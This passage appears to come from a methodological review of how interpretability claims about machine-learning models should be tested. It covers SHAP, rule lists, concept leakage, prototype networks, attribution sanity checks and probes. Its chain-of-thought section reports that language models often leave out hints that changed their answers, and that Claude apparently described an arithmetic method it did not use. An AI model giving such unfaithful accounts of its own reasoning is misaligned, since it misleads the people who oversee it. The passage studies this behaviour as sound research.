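The class of model often determines whether a method can run. Tools that read a network's activations can't be used on a decision tree, which has no activations. A tool made for one language model may also not work on another. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used separate sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Qwen.

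A larger system can be harder or easier to explain. People who can follow five rules may be unable to follow 500. Karvonen and colleagues found that more capable models showed fewer odd behaviours with a concrete cause, which left less for a simple explanation to capture. But when they trained models to explain their own behaviour, the larger of two models went from 59% to 68% accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced its answer, while the smaller one did not improve.

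Data matters because a model can learn only the patterns in its training examples. A success on one hospital's records may therefore not carry over to a hospital that records different things, even if both use the same type of model.

The Gemini results show why the audience matters. Gemini and Opus had the same natural-language autoencoder and the same claims about the same model, but Gemini's score fell sharply while Opus's barely changed. Both readers were AI systems, but there is little reason to expect people with different training to be more alike.

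Authors probably overlook the task most often, since a method that explains a model for one purpose seems like it should explain it for another. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making a model's written reasoning more faithful. It gained 35 percentage points on questions where researchers had planted a hint, but only two on a broader set of questions.

Some results do transfer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own answers, then tested it on planted hints, which had not been part of that training. Before the training, it nearly always replied that removing the hint would change its answer. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral question, it gave this reply in 82% of the cases where the hint mattered and 9% of those where it did not. When the hint was a cue in an exam question, the figures were 83% and 53%. The training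 helped much less on exam questions, and the team had to run both tests to find that out.

Not every claim needs all five to match. Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on who reads it, so a paper that claims only faithfulness can ignore the audience, but one that claims doctors will understand the explanation has to consider it. If something important doesn't match, running a new test may be easier than defending the citation. For example, CHIVE's investigations for the evaluation cost about $1.90 each in fees for the investigating model.

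### Rewriting an unsupported sentence

Suppose a paper introduces a model that predicts which emergency patients will need intensive care, and states, "Our model is interpretable, since methods such as SHAP can explain its predictions." The authors should replace this sentence, and the right replacement depends on what they have done. The figures below are invented.

Researchers who have not run SHAP can write: "We have not tested whether doctors can understand this model. SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so other researchers can apply it to our published model."

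Researchers who have run SHAP and checked its scores against the model can write: "We took 500 patients from outside the training data and set the three inputs with the highest SHAP scores to typical values. This changed the predicted risk by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points when we did the same to three randomly chosen inputs. On these patients, the inputs with the highest SHAP scores affected the prediction more than random ones did. We have not tested whether doctors can use the scores."

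If researchers have also run an experiment with the intended users, they can add: "We randomly assigned 60 emergency doctors to see patients' records with or without SHAP scores. Those who saw the scores correctly predicted the model's rating for 78% of new patients, compared with 64% for those who did not. We have not tested whether the scores improve decisions about treatment."

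## Is a simple or transparent design enough by itself?

A simple design is enough to show that an explanation is faithful, but not that the intended readers can follow the explanation or use it to make better decisions.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for simple designs. A post hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, people could use it instead. So if they still need the original, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users often can't tell which. A model that is interpretable by design avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second model to explain it.

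Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. A program called CORELS, which searches for short rule lists, produced this alternative from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
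2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know they need to. Errors are also less likely when filling in a short list. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

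CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of adding a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods, which add conditions one at a time, may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin makes this argument mainly for data with inputs that are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability suits every field.

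As an argument about faithfulness, this is convincing. But it would apply equally to a list of 10,000 rules, which nobody could follow.

### When a readable model gets too big

A decision tree with 4,095 questions is as explicit as the four lines above. If the tree is balanced, a decision about any one defendant takes only 12 questions (2^12 − 1 = 4,095), so a patient reader could follow it. But to find out how the tree treats young defendants in general, the reader might have to inspect thousands of branches. A paper presenting such a tree may be able to claim that people can understand its individual decisions, but not that they can understand the whole tree.

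Even a much smaller tree may be too difficult for people. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of how well people understand image classifiers, Kim, Meister and colleagues wanted to test a tree with 511 decision points and at most 10 steps per image. The tree overwhelmed people in the pilot studies, so the main study asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and to say how a small change to the input would affect those outputs. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, similarly argues that interpretability fades as a model takes more inputs. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, plus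 or minus two. This finding is a sensible guide for designing a model, but it doesn't show that particular readers can follow a particular seven-rule list.

### An experiment with visible weights

Even a model that people can follow may not help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

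In the first experiment, the researchers split 1,250 people between these four versions and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-fact model with its weights guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

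Being able to predict the small model's output did not lead people to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the small model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the large, hidden model did. They would have done better to follow it, since it was more accurate than they were.

The results were worse when the model made a serious mistake. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with all prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

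The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, seeing the weights did make participants worse at this, unless a message warned them about the unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers could therefore prevent the harm by changing how people used the model.

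The participants were lay people using one kind of model, and estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms. The visible weights hindered the participants in estimating prices but helped the researchers, who were specialists looking for a flaw. The researchers saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this.

### Unreadable inputs and leaking concepts

A short formula is still hard to understand if people can't interpret its inputs. As Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), linear models and decision trees rest on the assumption that their inputs match human concepts. This is true of age and number of arrests but not of a single pixel.

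Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve this problem for images and other raw data. In a bird classifier, for example, one network scores the image on named concepts, such as "black wings", and a second step predicts the species from the scores. Users can read the scores and correct any that are wrong. The scores explain the prediction properly only if each one contains just the information its name suggests. Often a score contains more, which researchers call leakage.

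Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to score the remaining digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was always no, so the concepts were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second network that relied on them should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities that varied slightly with the digit's shape, and the second network had learned to use those variations. Rounding each score to yes or no removes these variations, but the team found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about simple images.

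Leakage could be dangerous in a hospital. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Because spread is not one of the concepts, the model may learn to encode signs of it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

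Parisini and colleagues say that a concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the correct output, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Authors can test for leakage without human participants. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the correct output and checks whether the model's scores for them predict that output better than their true values do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts, shuffling them should reduce it to guessing, and replacing its concept scores with the true values should not make it less accurate. The paper's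 new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design leaked strongly.

However, a model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the task in four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Authors therefore also need to change the concepts and check that the output changes. Barbiero and colleagues did this with language models built around concepts. Changing a concept affected the next word only about a third as much in a model with an unrestricted route around its concepts as in a model without one.

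Some researchers think that leakage can be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the named concepts rarely cover everything a task requires, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. On a bird-recognition task with 22 concepts, a model designed to avoid leakage was right 48% of the time, while one with 500 extra, unnamed numbers was right 73% of the time. With suitable training, the second model still improved when the researcher corrected its concepts. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most claims that leakage reduces interpretability are unfalsifiable, because the people making them don't define the term.

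That is a fair criticism of the vague claim, but the definite claim that a model identifies birds from 22 named concepts would be false for the more accurate model. Its extra 26 percentage points of accuracy almost certainly came from the unnamed numbers. The authors could still claim that correcting the concepts improves the predictions, which the experiment tested.

### Do people see the resemblance?

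For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might call a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are a faithful explanation, but people may not see the resemblance.

Kim and colleagues tested two such designs in a study of 950 people, with 50 in each experiment. ProtoPNet adds up an image's similarities to the model's prototypes, while ProtoTree, the tree with 511 decision points, uses prototypes to choose which branch to follow. Participants saw photos of birds with the model's explanations but without the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

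| What participants did | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct prediction out of four (25% by chance) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Their ratings of how similar two image parts looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). They did understand how decision trees work, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one.

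Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that Kim and colleagues asked for ratings on vague scales and hid numbers that the models use. In their own experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten most important prototypes for each image, each with the model's relative confidence in the match and a number that stood for a species. Participants used this information to predict ProtoPNet's output correctly 96% of the time. But when people were asked whether the matched image parts were similar, they said yes for only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches. The best of the six prototype designs reached 43%.

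Both results can be true, because participants could predict the output without looking at the birds, by checking which species number appeared most often with high confidence. The researchers had also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's decision. The 96% is good evidence that people can follow the last step, in which the model adds up its matches, but not that they understand why the model matched one patch of feathers with another, which is the main attraction of a prototype network.

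### Which claims need a test with people?

Researchers disagree about how much of an interpretability claim needs testing with people. Suh and colleagues hold that only people can confirm that a system is understandable, and they counted "explainable by design" papers without an experiment as having no human evaluation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise write that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". Barbiero and colleagues think authors can settle much of the question without participants.

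Their theory starts from premises about the user. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three:

1. The model uses each concept as the user does. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's.
2. The output depends only on the concepts. Changing the background of a photo must not change the prediction if the concepts stay the same.
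3. The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions.

Once authors have chosen their premises, they can prove or measure whether a model satisfies them, and Barbiero and colleagues see no need for a user study for this. They do want studies of the parts that depend on users, such as the choice of premises and the way authors present the model. They also accept that a user study could refute the claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether authors who have shown only the formal part may call their model interpretable.

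Barbiero and colleagues say the structure of ProtoPNet, a prototype network, meets the second and third conditions, but that somebody has to establish the first after training. The low similarity judgements support their caution about the first. Their claim about the third is more doubtful, because ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes for the bird images, and Davoodi and colleagues say we can't expect a person to look at them all. Users may be able to work through a weighted sum in principle, but only a test with people can show whether they can work through one this long.

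A proof supports statements about the model, such as "Two patients with the same five concept scores always receive the same prediction." A successful test with people supports statements such as "Triage nurses correctly predicted the model's output for 90% of new patients" (an invented figure). Neither shows that nurses make fewer mistakes with the model. Authors who have only a proof should name the property they proved instead of calling the model interpretable, because many readers will take that word as a claim about people. Testing a claim about people may cost less than authors expect. Kim and colleagues spent $70 on one of their experiments with 50 participants, although designing such a study also takes a lot of time and expertise.

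## How can a paper show that an explanation is true of its model?

A paper can show that an explanation is true of its model by using the explanation to predict what will happen when the model or its input changes, and then making the change. For example, if an explanation correctly ranks income above postcode as the reason for a credit score, changing the income should move the score more than changing the postcode. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) add in *Interpretable Deep Learning* that authors have to check an explanation method in a way like this before using its output to judge how interpretable a model is.

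Most existing tests were designed for feature attributions. The common ones involve deleting features, retraining the model without them, randomising the model's weights, or planting a known cause.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

In a deletion test, the researcher removes features from an input one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly.

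A model computes f = 3a + 2b + 0c with a = b = c = 1, and deleting a feature means setting it to 0. One explanation ranks the features a, b, c, and another ranks them c, a, b.

| Features deleted | Output, order a, b, c | Output, order c, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| One | 2 | 5 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

The average output is 1.75 for the order a, b, c and 3 for the order c, a, b. A lower average is better, so the test correctly favours the ranking that starts with a. The test works here because the model adds up separate contributions and handles a zero like any other value, but many models do neither.

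For example, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present, so when both are present, deleting only one doesn't change the output. Suppose that those features, a and b, are both present and that the model ignores a third feature, c. Deleting the features in the order a, c, b gives the outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, and so does the order c, a, b. The two rankings get the same score, although the first starts with a real cause and the second with c. Deleting a and b together would show that they matter.

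Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen. Removing pixels from a photo leaves blank patches, and the output may change because of the patches, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this with a network that correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photos. Replacing a random 90% of each photo's pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photos with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original network must have failed largely because the damaged photos were unlike its training data.

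One remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a named set of changes, such as masking words, if its scores predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. This definition makes a claim of faithfulness testable but narrower, because the claim doesn't cover changes outside the named set.

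Even a good score on natural-looking inputs leaves some doubt about whether an attribution is true of the model. In an insertion test, which is deletion in reverse, the researcher starts with a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels until the output recovers. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the output can recover without the internal features that produced the original prediction. The attribution can then score well even though the model is giving the same answer for a different reason.

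### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the strange photos by retraining. Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images. Repeat this five times, because results vary from run to run.
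4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution was at finding useful pixels.

With retraining, three basic attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually worse, on all three image collections. The same methods had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy attributions of the same image did far better than random.

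This test is flawed because the retrained network isn't the one being explained. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that uses only the feature x₁, although x₂ would work equally well. An attribution that correctly identifies x₁ will fail the test, because when x₁ is removed, the retrained model switches to x₂ and stays just as accurate.

An attribution can also pass without containing any information about the model. Suppose every image has two pixels and the correct label depends only on the first. An attribution that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score, whichever pixel the model uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with a similar example and shows that something like it happens with real images. Retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half of each bird photo as scattered random pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle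 of the same size. Neither choice depended on the model, but the rectangle was more likely to hide a whole bird.

Blurring an attribution improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring only makes the attribution more like a rectangle and can't add information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed areas may explain part of that success. Authors who use this test should compare their attributions with random regions of a similar shape as well as with random pixels.

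### Randomising the model's weights

An attribution can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on the model. For example, highlighting a bird's outline can seem to explain why a network labeled a photo "bird", even though an edge detector can draw that outline without any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple check, which is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the attribution each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so an attribution that depends on that learning should change.

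Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation to give cleaner pictures. Its pictures did not change at all, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM. Some other methods gave mixed results. Their scores changed sign more or less at random, but the bird remained visible, so a person comparing the pictures could easily have missed the difference.

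In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network couldn't have learned what a handwritten zero looks like, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. They concluded that methods failing these checks can't help debug a model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) weakened that verdict on Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld noted that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond to it. They built images with two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backprop then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the check. Yona and Greenfeld still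 agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the check, when done carefully, is so easy to pass that it doesn't help authors choose between methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two more problems. Random noise gets an excellent score because it changes completely every time. A faithful attribution may score worse because parts of it should stay the same. If a network's early layers ignore the surface of a lake, the surface can't affect the output whatever the later layers do, so a faithful attribution should leave it blank both before and after those later layers are randomized.

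The check can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence. Nauta and colleagues call passing necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Some authors still treat a pass as stronger evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) rightly ran the check on its own image classifier's attributions and found that they changed a lot. The paper took this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but attributions that were only noise would also have passed the check.

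### Planting a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting up the training so that they know what the model uses. Zhou and colleagues did this with photos of birds. They gave each photo one of two labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could help predict the label. They then altered all the photos that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, and trained a network to predict the labels. A network that does this with more than 95% accuracy must be relying on the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the altered area.

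Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were that accurate. None of the five attribution methods was reliable on them. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution on the altered area when that area already covered 40% of the image. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at showing that a network had responded to its absence. They were also unreliable on faint alterations, which people most need help finding.

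Relabelling the photos is essential. In an earlier test, other researchers placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and assumed that an accurate model must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images did well when shown only the background and when shown only the animal, so it was unclear which one the attribution should highlight.

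A similar doubt applies to artificial data in general. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) placed geometric shapes on crowded cartoon backgrounds unrelated to the label. An accurate model must use the shapes, but it might need only one corner of a triangle, and then an explanation that highlights the whole triangle would be wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that researchers can be certain of the correct attributions only if they also build the model by hand. For example, if the model is f = 3a + 2b + 0c, any method that gives c a high score is wrong.

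Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their explanation method on a model with a planted cause before using it on the real one. A failure in this test is more informative than a success. If a method misses a watermark that the researchers planted, they have little reason to trust it to find one they don't know about. A method that finds the watermark may still miss a subtler cause. Similarly, the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study uncovered planted secrets but did not help with ordinary behaviour.

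### The dispute over attention weights

A planted cause also helped clarify a long argument about attention. Many networks that process text compute attention weights, numbers that add up to 1 and determine how much each position in the text contributes to the next step. Because the weights are part of the model's calculation, authors often displayed them as an explanation of which words mattered.

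In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. They could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention is explanation depends on what one means by explanation. The two sides judged attention by different criteria, and neither had data in which the important words were known for certain.

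Zhou and colleagues created such data from beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. Their model predicted the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than if the model had spread its attention evenly. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

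*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. The weights apply to intermediate results, which already mix information from several words. A high weight at the position of "beer" may therefore reflect the "the" in front of it. The experiment used an older kind of network with a single attention step, but today's language models have many such steps, so they mix information even more.

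Authors can still use attention weights to show where a model moves information. If they claim that the weights show which words caused an output, they have to test that claim like any other attribution.

### Why the tests disagree

The verdict on Guided Backprop depends on who tested it and how:

| Test | Result for Guided Backprop |
|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, using standard image collections | Failed |
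| Yona and Greenfeld randomised the weights, using specially designed images | Passed |
| Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with a blurred copy | Much better than the plain gradient |
| Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained | No better than random pixels |

These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. Randomising the weights shows whether the attribution depends on what the model learned. Blurring parts of an image shows whether the current model's output depends on them. Retraining shows how much the removed pixels revealed about the correct label.

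Even a single kind of test can rank features differently, depending on what the researcher puts in place of a missing feature. Suppose the model f = 3a + 2b + 0c scores a loan applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. Setting a to 0 lowers the score by 3 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 2, so a is more important. But if typical applicants have a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, replacing a with its typical value lowers the score by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while replacing b lowers it by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so b is more important. Both rankings are correct, because the first measures how much each feature contributes to the score and the second measures how much it contributes to the difference between this applicant's score and a typical applicant's.

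Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask authors to state theirs.

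A method can also be right about one aspect of a feature and wrong about another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. In one of its two set-ups, the scores had a modest correlation with how much each feature mattered (0.256) but none with whether it pushed the output up or down (−0.054). A paper that reported only the first figure could call SHAP moderately faithful, and readers might then wrongly trust the scores' plus and minus signs to show the direction of each feature's effect.

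Authors who call their explanations faithful should therefore name the test they used and say why it fits their claim. If they claim to show which words the current output depends on, they can delete or replace those words in a way the model encountered in training. If they claim that their method can find hidden shortcuts, they should plant some in a model and check whether the method finds them. They also need to report what they substituted for deleted features and how randomly chosen features scored. They should report the results of every test they ran, because so many tests are available that most methods will do well on one of them. They need separate evidence to show that a faithful explanation helps anyone understand the model.

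### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Papers on language models sometimes call a system interpretable because it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A chain of thought can be readable without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. For example, when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method that it apparently hadn't used.

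The most common test uses hints. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
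4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

Three fairly small models produced reasoning that was unfaithful by this measure at least 80% of the time, for every type of hint and every set of questions. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, for instance as black squares beside the suggested answer, the rate was close to 100%. Two larger models did somewhat better, with rates as low as 65% on one set of questions.

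These percentages depend on another language model, which labeled whether each text mentioned the hint. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, but because few texts mentioned a hint, a model could reach that rate while missing most of the mentions. This one found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The missed and false mentions roughly cancel out in the overall rate, so the finding that most texts left out the hint probably holds, but the label on any single text is unreliable.

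Results also vary with the type of hint and with which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of open reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, and found that they acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models that mention a hint in their thinking text but leave it out of the answer that users see. A companion study of 12 models found a gap between the thinking text and the answer. A user who sees only the answer may therefore learn less than a researcher who reads both.

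Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written reasoning doesn't count as an explanation. They accept that it can be useful for communication and for spotting unwanted behaviour, but think that authors should check it against what happens inside the model. There is also evidence that some reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study of models' activations, which found that models sometimes settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning anyway.

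Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so reasoning that omits the hint may still be accurate about the rest. To test this, they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using that reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models.

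They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. They took text that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The effect of the text is the average of

p(x, c′) − p(x, c),

where x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning written without the hint, c′ is the reasoning written with it, and p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions.

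This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the model's answer, but the reasoning can still mislead anyone who uses it to explain where the answer came from. The text made the model more likely to choose B, and a reader would see arguments for B with no sign that a professor's opinion had prompted them.

Their other main result has a similar weakness. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance was nearly 90% for one model, which they take as a sign that single responses are incomplete. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in the formatting. People also usually read only one response, so it doesn't help them much if another would have mentioned the hint.

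Still, the reply answers the strongest version of the criticism. A model's reasoning may be informative even if it fails to mention a hint, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all of it is faithful. The hint test measures whether a model reports one known influence, so passing it doesn't show that the model would report others. Training a model to pass may do little to make it report others, since the training method Karvonen and colleagues cite barely helped beyond planted hints.

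### What to report about written reasoning

Authors who rely on written reasoning should first say whether they mean the full thinking text, a summary of it, or the explanation in the final answer. They should then report results from at least two kinds of test, because the hint test shows what the text leaves out, while deleting or editing the text shows whether the model uses it. Researchers have replaced all the reasoning with dots, cut it short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and compares the answers that follow. This can show whether a hint led to one bad step or slightly biased the whole argument.

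In the hint test, the number of answers the hint changed matters as much as the percentage of those cases in which the model admitted using it. If the hint changed only ten answers out of 1,000, the percentage is based on ten cases. Models also change their answers by chance, so authors should ask each question several times without the hint to see how often this happens. If a language model judged whether the texts mentioned the hint, authors should report how many real mentions it missed and how many it falsely reported, instead of a single rate of agreement.

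A paper that had done all this could write the following, with invented figures: "A hint changed the model's answer on 400 of 2,000 questions, compared with 30 when we simply asked again. The full thinking text mentioned the hint in 240 of the 400 cases. Replacing the text with dots changed 45% of the answers. We have not tested whether the model reports influences other than these hints." This is more useful to a reader than saying the model is interpretable because it explains its reasoning.

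## What evidence supports a claim about a model's internal parts?

Researchers may say that a part of a model contains some information, that changing the part changes the output, or that the part is how the model does something. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

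### One example at three levels

Suppose researchers want to know how a language model recognises the sentiment of a film review, meaning whether the review is positive or negative. They record one layer's activations on many reviews and train a probe, a small classifier, to read the sentiment from them. In an example that Joshi and colleagues made up, a probe on layer 12 is right about 92% of new texts. This is association, which in symbols is

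p(s | h) ≠ p(s),

where s is the sentiment and h is the layer's activations. Knowing h changes the probability of s, so somebody can extract sentiment from layer 12. That doesn't show that the model does so. The activations also carry traces of the review's words, and the probe may have learned for itself that "dreadful" is a bad sign.

To reach the second level, researchers have to change the activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this with several small models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They treated a layer's activations as a point in a space with many dimensions and looked for a direction in that space that runs from negative to positive text. They found similar directions with all five methods they tried, including a probe.

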